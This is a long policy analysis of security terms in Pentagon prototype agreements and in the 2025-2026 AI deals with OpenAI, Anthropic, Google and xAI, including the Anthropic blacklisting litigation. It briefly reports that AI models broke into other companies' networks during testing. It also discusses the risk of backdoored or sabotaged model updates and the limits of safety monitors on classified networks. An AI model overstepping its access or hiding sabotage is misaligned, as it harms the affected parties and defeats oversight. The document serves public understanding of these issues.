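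Arrington explained that officials could still "call it out" in an agreement's technical specifications, which means someone would have to add the requirement each time. The acquisition rules supply a standard clause for an ordinary contract once the program office has chosen a level, but no rule does that for a prototype agreement.

A later Pentagon memorandum likewise told program managers to choose a CMMC level even for agreements outside the acquisition regulation. But in November 2025, lawyers at the law firm Covington wrote that it was unclear whether the department's current leadership would insist on this. The instruction was to the government's managers, so a company whose agreement contained no CMMC level would have no duty to get one.

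The July 2026 suspension added to the doubt. The Department of War describes the order from its chief information officer as permitting program offices to include level 1 or level 2 self-assessments in "all procurement requests", which is weaker than instructing them to choose a level. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a request for a prototype agreement, which is not a procurement contract. The Department of War (2026) announced that the review that followed aimed partly to lower barriers for "non-traditional businesses", the companies that prototype agreements are meant to attract.

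An agreements officer can still ask for a self-assessment, since the parties may agree to anything lawful. The officer could probably ask for an outside assessment too, because the order to remove those requirements was addressed to contracting officers. But the department has just suspended outside assessments in its ordinary contracts, so a request for one would be hard to defend to a reluctant company or a superior in a hurry. For now, an officer can realistically expect a self-assessment at most, and whether to ask for one is up to the officer.

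### Should security be negotiable?

Supporters of negotiation argue that standard clauses drive away commercial companies and suit new technology poorly. Critics reply that the quality of negotiated security terms depends on the negotiator's skill, and that negotiation favors companies with bargaining power and bypasses public rulemaking. The evidence gives limited support to both sides.

Security rules cost companies money, as they told the Pentagon in the consultation on CMMC. Companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards probably contributed to the Pentagon's decision to suspend the next phase of CMMC, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*.

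However, a prototype agreement saves a company those costs only if it leaves out the standard. DARPA's model agreements and the defense industry consortium's agreement both keep NIST SP 800-171, so a company that receives controlled information still has to pay for most of the same measures. The Department of Defense named certified pricing data, intellectual property reporting, payment procedures and extensive audits as examples of burdens that these agreements can lift, but it did not name cybersecurity. The cost argument is therefore strong for accounting rules but much weaker for security.

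The same difficulties also complicate the critics' argument. Most defense contracts have contained the main cyber clause for years. If many companies still struggle to meet the standard, making a term mandatory does not ensure compliance.

Nearly all the money in prototype agreements goes to projects in which a nontraditional contractor plays a significant part, and the Department of Defense estimated in 2024 that small businesses received 30 to 40 percent of the awards by number. These high figures fit the claim that flexible terms attract companies that would not otherwise work with the military.

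A nontraditional contractor may already have defense experience. The guide explains that the definition covers nearly all small businesses, and even companies that work only for the Pentagon, because full cost accounting standards apply only to companies with at least $50 million in certain kinds of contract. The department also could not tell how the money in mixed projects was divided between the nontraditional participant and the lead company. Nor do these totals show which freedom to negotiate terms mattered to the companies. A startup that signed a prototype agreement to protect its intellectual property might have accepted the standard cyber clause without complaint.

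The claim that security terms in particular keep companies away from defense work is plausible but unproven. Better evidence would come from companies that turned down defense work and gave security clauses as the reason, or from comparing similar projects with and without those clauses.

The best argument for negotiating security terms is that they can be fitted to new technology. The standard clauses concentrate on government information and do not mention model weights. In a negotiated agreement, the parties can decide who may copy a fine-tuned model, whether the developer may keep users' prompts, and what happens to both when the project ends. An officer limited to the standard clauses would have to stretch terms like "covered defense information" to address the same subjects.

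But the freedom to add terms also makes it possible to omit them. For example, the standard cloud clause limits how a provider uses government data, but that limit is missing from both DARPA's articles and the defense industry consortium's cyber article. It may be the most valuable part of the clause for an AI project.

Little direct evidence exists on how well agreements officers negotiate security terms, but the available evidence gives some reason for concern. Training requirements vary between organizations, few officials seem to know the regulation on prototype agreements, and the published model agreements contain copying errors and outdated references. These problems do not prove that the resulting agreements are insecure, but they suggest that good terms depend on whether a particular officer has access to the right specialist.

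The guide also warns that these agreements are not always faster than ordinary contracts, partly because every term is negotiable. A standard security term that both sides already understood could speed up an award.

The critics are right that the public has little say in these terms. The Pentagon can change its guide without asking for comments, and the government need not release a company's proposal under the Freedom of Information Act for five years after the company submits it. The CMMC clause, by contrast, went through an interim rule in 2020, a public proposal in 2024 and a final rule in September 2025, according to Learn Laws' summary of the agenda.

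That rulemaking was also slow, taking five years in which AI models changed greatly. The resulting rule was not very permanent either, because the Pentagon suspended the next phase by memorandum eight months after the clause took effect. The department has also moved many of its other procurement rules into temporary memoranda. Contracts and other transactions still differ in how much public scrutiny they receive, but less than they did a few years ago.

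### A short mandatory minimum

A middle course would make a few terms compulsory and leave the rest open. Judging by the gaps in the published models, the minimum could be as short as this:

- If a company's own system will hold controlled unclassified information, the agreement names the security standard and its revision.
- The agreement repeats the incident reporting terms that federal regulation already requires.
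- The company uses nonpublic government data only for the project, unless the agreements officer approves another use in writing.
- The same terms bind any subcontractor that receives the data.

Each term depends on the data, so a trial of a chatbot on published documents would trigger none of them. The Army's test with technical manuals would trigger the first three, and the fourth if the developer passed the manuals to another company. The parties could still negotiate equivalent measures, deadlines for closing gaps and any terms specific to the model.

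The extra cost should be small where officials follow the guide, since they should already be asking for NIST SP 800-171. It would be larger for companies that have persuaded an officer to drop the standard. Supporters of negotiation could fairly object that some of those companies might leave, and that short lists of compulsory clauses tend to grow. A minimum might also encourage hurried officers to require only that and never discuss the model itself.

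These agreements already have compulsory terms. Congress requires a clause on auditors' access in most agreements above $5 million, a regulation requires the reporting terms, and a Pentagon memorandum requires the clause on Chinese telecommunications equipment. Part 3 would be the natural place for a security minimum, because the department would have to consult the public before adding it. But a new rule would face resistance, because the Department of War currently emphasizes deregulation and advances new rules only when they are required by statute, needed for higher-level policy, or essential to national security. A memorandum would be quicker to issue, but a later official could withdraw it just as quickly.

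## What do the 2025 agreements with four AI developers say about security?

The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI allow the Pentagon to share sensitive military information with the companies. In return, the companies provide access to their best models and advice on AI. What the companies must do to protect the information is much less clear, because the government blacked out many passages before releasing the agreements and the main news reports on them focus on military uses of AI. The best-documented security requirement comes from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI site, where the deployed versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok operate at Impact Level 5.

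### The awards

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. OpenAI's agreement began on June 16, 2025. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to all four companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 percent of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a data vendor's copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, gives this figure, as do HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590013* for Google. The Pentagon's announcement of the fourth award, reprinted in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), gives the same amount. Together, the four companies started with about $8 million out of a possible $800 million. OpenAI's record still showed a total of about $2 million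 when officials last updated it, in March 2026.

The July awards were for work in areas such as command and control, cyber operations and uncrewed systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025). A pilot in one of those areas could use data that an adversary would want, even if the first payment is small.

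The fourth award went to AIQ Phase LLC, a name not on CDAO's list of four companies. xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase, since the other three recipients are clearly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Which company signed each agreement could affect security, because an agreement binds the company that signs it. Anthropic signed as Anthropic PBC, but OpenAI and Google signed as OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector LLC. A cybersecurity article that covers only the signatory's systems, as DARPA's model article does, might not cover research servers that belong to a parent company. The parties can solve this by naming affiliates in the agreement.

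The records for OpenAI and AIQ Phase both list significant participation by a nontraditional contractor and no funding from outside the government. Those two agreements therefore appear to have qualified under the first of the four conditions in section 4022, and the companies did not have to share the cost.

Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement. OpenAI's record originally listed an end date of June 2026, which officials later moved to June 2027. A security term missing from the original text would have stayed missing for the extra year unless someone added it.

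### How the documents became public

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and reported on them in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes them as paperwork from the 2025 deals and later amendments, much of it heavily redacted. The legal group has a page for the documents on its website.

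The set is incomplete. Its only document on deployment to classified networks is OpenAI's version of February 27, 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors. The government also blacked out the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Some of the released pages may also not be final. OpenAI and the Pentagon say two of the OpenAI documents are drafts released by mistake. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the request asked only for signed, final documents and that none of those released is marked as a draft. It reports no such dispute over the original 2025 agreements.

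The two stories quote provisions on collaboration, deliverables and military use. They do not report what the agreements say about cybersecurity standards, breach reporting, foreign access, data rights, publication or subcontractors. This omission is weak evidence that such terms are missing, because reporters investigating whether AI companies help the military choose targets would have little reason to quote routine security clauses.

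Searching the released pages only for clause numbers could miss these terms. DARPA's model agreements show that an agreement can impose most of the main cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, without naming it. "Covered defense information", "72 hours" and "800-171" would be better search terms. Even then, a security requirement could be in a statement of work or a blacked-out deliverable rather than its own article.

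### What the Pentagon and the companies share

All four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. The companies give the Pentagon access to their most capable large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and feedback on its plans for AI. They also offer briefings on how well their models perform, how customers use them and what the next models may be able to do. Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

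Google's agreement also provides for seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how US adversaries use the technology. The briefings can take place in classified or unclassified settings.

The Intercept reports that the agreements also allow the Pentagon to share three types of information with the companies. It does not report which information officials have actually shared, and the security duties depend on what they shared.

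| What a company may receive | Why it could be sensitive | What protects it if the agreement has no security term |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets for military tasks | The questions or answers could come from controlled manuals or personnel records | Export law, if the data is controlled technical data, but no general duty to meet NIST SP 800-171 |
| Briefings on military missions and threats | They could reveal plans, weaknesses or intelligence | The industrial security rules, if the briefing is classified |
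| Plans and strategies for adopting AI | They could show which capabilities the Pentagon lacks | Very little, if the plans are unclassified and contain no technical data |

The benchmark datasets deserve the most attention because they give the companies a reason to hold Pentagon data outside government systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring a model's performance. A useful military benchmark needs realistic material, and a developer would often want to run it on its own computers, where it can test many versions of a model quickly. Officials could keep Pentagon data off those computers by using invented or public examples, or by running the test in a government cloud.

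Classified briefings are easier to deal with because the industrial security rules, including those on clearances and storage, apply regardless of the agreement.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. That closeness matters more for security than the amount of money, because a company that only sold licenses would have little need for threat briefings or test data.

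### The agreements compared

In the table, "present" means that The Intercept reports the term, and "redacted" means that the government released the heading but blacked out the text. "Absent" means that The Intercept found no such section in the company's released documents. "Not released" means that the relevant version is still secret. "Not reported" means that neither story describes the term, though it may be in the released pages, either readable or blacked out.

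| Term and version | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way information sharing, 2025 | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Tabletop exercises with company experts, 2025 | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Forecasts of AI risks, 2025 | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Cybersecurity standard for company systems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
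| Cyber incident reporting | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Foreign access to the technology | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Data rights and use of government data for training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Subcontractor security | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
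| Company engineers placed with military users, 2026 classified-network version | Present | No such version signed | Not released | Not released |
| "System Oversight" section | Redacted (February 27, 2026) | Not reported | Absent from released documents | Absent from released documents |

The oversight section in the last row appears in OpenAI's classified-network version. The government has not released the equivalent documents for Google and xAI, so their agreements could contain the same section. Only the title of OpenAI's section is public, so it could cover something other than cybersecurity, such as human supervision of the model's decisions.

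The table supports few conclusions about which company accepted the strictest terms. In the first three rows, The Intercept attributes much of the same language to all four agreements, which suggests that CDAO started from a common text. If so, the original security articles may also be similar, but the companies could have negotiated those articles separately. Google's additional briefings show that the texts were not identical.

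### Cybersecurity and incident reporting

The four agreements share language that lists "cybersecurity," along with intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, among the fields in which the Pentagon hopes to improve AI models through repeated testing and refinement. Cybersecurity here is a use for the technology, and the language does not require a company to secure its own network.

The agreements probably contain some cybersecurity term, because both the Pentagon's guide and DARPA's model agreements call for NIST SP 800-171 where a company's systems will hold controlled unclassified information. This inference rests on common practice, so it cannot show whether a developer negotiated equivalent measures, got extra time to comply, or promised to keep all controlled data off its systems.

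The agreements are more likely to include a term on incident reporting, because 32 CFR 236.4 requires one if covered defense information will be on the company's systems. A realistic benchmark dataset could easily meet that condition. If an agreement has no reporting term, officials either expected to share no such information or overlooked the regulation.

The companies also agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict problems that forthcoming models could cause. The agreements say that frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, can help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise". These forecasts don't replace incident reports, because a developer could brief the Pentagon well on how future models might help hackers without mentioning that someone had broken into its own servers the week before.

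Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the forecasts for another reason. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far contain little evidence. She would prefer independent assessments. The conflict is real, because a developer may exaggerate distant dangers that make its products seem powerful and play down present defects. But developers know things about unreleased models that an outside assessor could not easily discover. The Pentagon would be better off with both forecasts and independent assessments, and the forecasting provision, as reported, does not prevent it from commissioning its own tests.

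Khlaaf also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. A standard reporting clause might not cover such an event, because the break-in might not affect the developer's own covered systems or the protected information on them. To learn of it promptly, the Pentagon would need a term written for AI systems, such as a duty to report serious unintended actions by any model the Pentagon uses.

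### Personnel

Under the 2025 agreements, company staff meet military planners in briefings and exercises. Anyone who attended a classified session would need a clearance. The Intercept does not report a background check or citizenship requirement for unclassified sessions. A foreign researcher could therefore probably join an unclassified exercise, unless the agreement restricts attendance or export controls cover the material.

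OpenAI's version of February 27, 2026, goes further by placing company engineers with military users to help them install and use the system. The engineers can be posted to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US military operations in a region or for a function such as transport.

This provision changes the personnel risk because an engineer at a military headquarters might see how commanders work, which questions they ask the model and where it fails, even without copying a file. OpenAI's own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, describes these engineers as having security clearances and adds that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be involved. Alignment researchers study how to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

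Clearances do not determine what an engineer may bring back to the company in unclassified form, such as a general description of a fault the developer wants to fix in its commercial products. A project's classification form can address some of this by specifying whether performance data is classified. The agreement would need a term on reuse to cover the rest.

### Government data and model training

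The information-sharing provision allows briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". This wording is unusually permissive because it does not limit the technologies to military ones. If officials told a developer that its model misread a certain type of map, the developer could apparently use that to improve the model it sells to everyone.

Such reuse is partly the purpose of the arrangement, because the Pentagon wants commercial models to become more useful for its work. The agreements also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", which usually means testing a model, collecting its mistakes, adjusting it and testing it again. A common adjustment is to train the model on corrected examples of the tasks it got wrong.

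Training a language model on controlled documents carries a different risk from a briefing, because the model can memorize parts of the documents and later reproduce them for users who should not have them. A separate government model reduces this risk because fewer people can use it. The important term is therefore the one that specifies which models a company may train on which Pentagon data, but The Intercept does not report such a term for any of the four companies. It also does not report who may keep a refined model when the project ends.

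A company that wants reliable benchmark results will keep the test questions out of its training data, because a model trained on them can score well without being able to handle new ones. But this incentive disappears once the company no longer needs the test, and a company under pressure to show progress might prefer the higher score.

In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI publicly promises that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and is not used to train or improve its "public or commercial models". This wording does not rule out training a model that only the government uses. Fortune (2026) reports the promise more broadly, as a commitment not to train OpenAI's models on the data.

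The narrower wording is the better guide because it is OpenAI's own. It would prevent the most worrying outcome, in which a soldier's prompt reappears in the public version of ChatGPT. But the promise covers one deployment and would not automatically extend to benchmark datasets that OpenAI received directly under the prototype agreement. It is also only the company's description of its practice, so the Pentagon could enforce it as a contractual duty only if the agreement under which it bought the service included a similar term.

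### Foreign access, publication and subcontractors

The Intercept does not report an article like DARPA's, which requires a company to get consent before it transfers technology abroad. For a frontier developer, it would be hard to define what counts as a transfer under such an article. The company might use a method developed for the Pentagon in its next general model and then sell access to that model around the world. DARPA's exemption for product sales would probably allow this, but an agreement without the exemption might not.

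Without a foreign access article, neither export law nor the industrial security rules would give the Pentagon a general veto over licensing unclassified AI methods to a foreign firm.

Publication terms are also unreported. On February 28, 2026, the day after the classified-network version was signed, OpenAI published a post defending its agreement and describing some of its restrictions. The agreement may have allowed this, the Pentagon may have approved it, or OpenAI may have published the post without permission. Later, when The Intercept asked about the disputed draft, the company denied that certain language was in the final text but did not provide the full contract. The public can therefore learn selected terms from a company but cannot check them against the rest of the contract.

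A publication article could affect safety research too. Developers often publish test results for new models, and military benchmarks might reveal failures that other users should know about. A strict approval rule would let the Pentagon keep those results private, while a loose one could let a developer reveal which military tasks its model performs badly. DARPA's model agreements compromise by exempting fundamental research from approval, but that would not help much with a benchmark built around a particular military mission.

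The records for OpenAI and AIQ Phase list no subcontracts, but the companies may still rely on other firms. A developer that rents computing power under a general commercial contract might not count the cloud provider as a subcontractor for this project, even though the provider's machines could hold the Pentagon's data. Flow-down terms would cover the provider only if the agreement's definition of a subcontractor includes such firms.

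### GenAI.mil and Impact Level 5

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the service is cleared for Impact Level 5 and may be used for controlled unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced it as a secure platform for every member of the department. ChatGPT and Grok were later added, and Fortune reports that staff can use both for controlled unclassified information at the same level.

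The original agreements predate GenAI.mil by about five months, so they are unlikely to mention it by name, but they might still require a company to obtain whatever impact level a deployment needs. Neither of The Intercept's stories mentions GenAI.mil or establishes whether the Pentagon obtained these services under the prototype agreements, through later modifications or in separate purchases. The deployment clearly requires level 5, but it is unknown whether the agreements include that requirement.

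The requirement is still some evidence about security, because the government grants level 5 approval. A developer could not replace it with a promise in its agreement, and an agreements officer could not waive it to speed up a pilot.

If an Air Force mechanic pastes a page from a controlled maintenance manual into ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the page is within the approved environment, where level 5 safeguards apply. Under OpenAI's stated policy, it stays there. The company's office computers never hold it, so they do not need to meet NIST SP 800-171 on account of this page.

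If the model gives a dangerous answer and the mechanic reports it, an OpenAI engineer may need to see the manual page to find out what went wrong. If the engineer works inside the government environment, the same protections still apply. If someone sends the page to the company's own systems, level 5 approval no longer protects it, and the agreement's cybersecurity article determines how it must be protected. Export law might also determine which engineers may open the page.

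The impact level is therefore most informative about routine use and least informative about development work, which is what a prototype agreement pays for. Benchmark datasets, error records and fine-tuning data are the materials most likely to leave the government environment, but the public record contains no reported security standard for them.

A user who wants help with a secret report needs a different system, at level 6. Approval at level 5 does not guarantee that a model's answers are correct or that users will handle them properly. The Pentagon's press release on adding ChatGPT did not address concerns such as data leakage or factual errors, according to a news item on the website of the Pentagon's Joint Tactical Networking Center.

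Anthropic's model, Claude, was not among the three on GenAI.mil. When Anthropic announced its 2025 award, it referred to "accredited" versions of its business product and to Claude Gov, a set of models for government customers. Accreditation generally means that officials have approved a system for a certain use. It does not specify an impact level, so the term does not establish that Anthropic's products met the same requirement as the models on GenAI.mil.

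## What changed when the models moved onto classified networks?

In 2026 the Pentagon renegotiated its agreements with AI developers so that it could run more of their models on classified networks. Much of the extra security came from existing rules for classified work, including those on clearances and system authorization. The negotiations were mainly about what the military may do with a model and who controls its safeguards. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier.

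### How OpenAI's agreement changed

OpenAI's classified work grew out of its 2025 prototype agreement, which the two sides changed several times in early 2026.

| Date | Change | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | An expanded version, numbered P00003 | A signed page accepting P00003, and a text that both sides call a draft |
| February 27 | Use across classified networks | A redacted version, plus excerpts that OpenAI published |
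| March 2 | Limits on domestic surveillance | The wording, but no signed copy |
| By late March | End date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 | The federal award record |

The award record on HigherGov also shows that the agreement's potential value rose by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, so officials seem to have changed the terms without adding significant funding to this agreement.

### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" text

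The released text of P00003 required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses many military requests. For example, it declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before signing. The government's account changed several times:

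1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped answering questions.
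4. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the "correct document", without giving a date.

The corrected document does not appear to have become public by early December 2026, so the dispute is unresolved. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a draft can have the same number as the final modification. But the lawyer's first answer and the request's exclusion of drafts both suggest that it was not a draft. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase is in no "active" contract, which would be true even if a signed version had once contained it. The February 27 version has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

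Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean that the developer trains the model to answer questions about weapons but blocks certain uses with separate software. In either case, the phrase describes how the model should behave, not how OpenAI must protect the mission models or the military data it uses to refine them.

### What OpenAI says it agreed to

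On February 28, OpenAI described three protections in its classified agreement:

- **Cloud-only deployment:** the models run in data centers and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone.
- **Its own safety stack:** OpenAI chooses and runs the safeguards around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited requests. It says it won't supply models without safety training.
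- **Cleared staff:** OpenAI engineers and researchers with clearances stay involved.

The public evidence for these protections varies. The released February 27 version includes the provision on engineers, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement limits deployment to "cloud networks". Control of the safety stack is harder to confirm because the contract language OpenAI published doesn't mention it, though it could be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

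The published language lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on other rules, so it could weaken if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. The published text clearly supports this for only one document, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons that it cites by its January 2023 date. The text names the surveillance laws without specifying a version.

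After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, Axios' *Scoop* reports. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The new wording also covers personal information that the government buys from companies. The earlier text mentioned only "private information", which might have left out location records or browsing histories from data brokers.

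The two sides had not formally signed the additions when Axios published its story. The only released text on OpenAI's classified deployment predates the additions by three days, so it cannot show whether the two sides signed them later.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. It is unclear whether this assurance is in the contract, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that it was. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, argued that a real restriction would be in the contract and that only publishing it could settle the matter.

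OpenAI has also described the NSA limit in two different ways. The company wrote on its website that services to those agencies would require a "new agreement", but Altman wrote that they would require a "follow-on modification". A modification would probably be easier, since the two sides already have an agreement to amend.

### What a classified network adds

The clearance rules can delay a developer's classified work. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even with a facility clearance, a company can't assign an engineer to a problem on a secret network unless that engineer is also cleared.

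Work on a secret network also needs authorization separate from any approval for unclassified work. Anthropic's 2025 announcement named no impact level, but the court's order shows that Claude received authorization for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, the month before the company's award.

Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Those partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so some of the terms that governed the military's use of Claude were in agreements between private companies and not in the prototype agreement.

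The largest change for a developer is that it can see much less. On a commercial service, a developer can often monitor requests and intervene. The court found that Anthropic could not do either once the Pentagon had deployed its model:

- Anthropic could not read the military's prompts.
- A monitoring program gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything.
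- Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model.
- To update the model, Anthropic had to supply a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before approving it.

These limits protect military secrets, but they make usage restrictions hard to enforce. If an officer used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic would learn of it only if someone told the company. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" for this reason.

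OpenAI argues that its approach is stronger because it can check for prohibited uses itself, with classifiers that it runs and updates. Someone has to see what the classifiers detect, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance and may be unable to discuss the details with colleagues in San Francisco. The network's authorizing official may also have to approve changes to the software. OpenAI could have full discretion over its safeguards under the agreement and still depend on the Pentagon to install an update.

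### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in the fall of 2025, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an unclassified system. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

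Anthropic's policy already allowed a good deal of military work, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the remaining restrictions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

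The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An agreements officer would normally negotiate such a term, but Hegseth set it for the whole department. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft language by e-mail between December and early March.

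On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the designation implies that a company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that its product is essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and OpenAI signed its classified agreement.

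Hegseth also said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. These alternatives gave the Pentagon bargaining power, although the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that Claude had been the only AI system permitted in classified settings.

### The supply-chain designation

Congress gave the Pentagon the power to exclude risky technology suppliers mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth made the formal determination against Anthropic on March 3, and the department's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove the company's products within 180 days.

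In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to the company's conduct in the negotiations, writing that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations and became hostile in the press.

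Some of these claims had little evidence behind them. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called in real time. The memo also said that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. That claim was based on an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and the court could not tell what the executive's concern was. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

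The government also changed its technical argument. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government focused on the risk that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. That risk is more realistic, because tests can miss deliberately hidden behavior. But it applies to any developer that supplies a model whose workings outsiders can't inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other such models, so the remaining difference was whether the Pentagon trusted the company.

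### Two courts, two results

The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

On August 27, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also held that Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was arbitrary and that the company did not fit the law's definition. She found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

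The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it heard the case. The judges described Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation, according to an excerpt of the order on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

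Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's continued use in its systems created a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

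The appeals court's decision did not overturn Judge Lin's because the two rulings concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, but Judge Lin's ruling rejects the much broader ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. In early September, between the two decisions, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

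On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

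The fate of Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement is also unclear. The appeals court wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with the company. In the California case, the government later argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Judge Lin attributed this to her earlier order blocking the government's actions.

The Pentagon could have ended the relationship without calling Anthropic a security risk. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, contrasts the designation with the ordinary procurement channels for winding down a supplier's work. If the September ruling stands, other developers have reason to be cautious, because a dispute over permitted uses can contribute to their exclusion under a security law.

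### Terms on use and terms on security

Security terms specify how the parties must protect information and systems, while use terms specify what the Pentagon may do with a model. News coverage of the 2026 negotiations often treated the two together, partly because some provisions do both.

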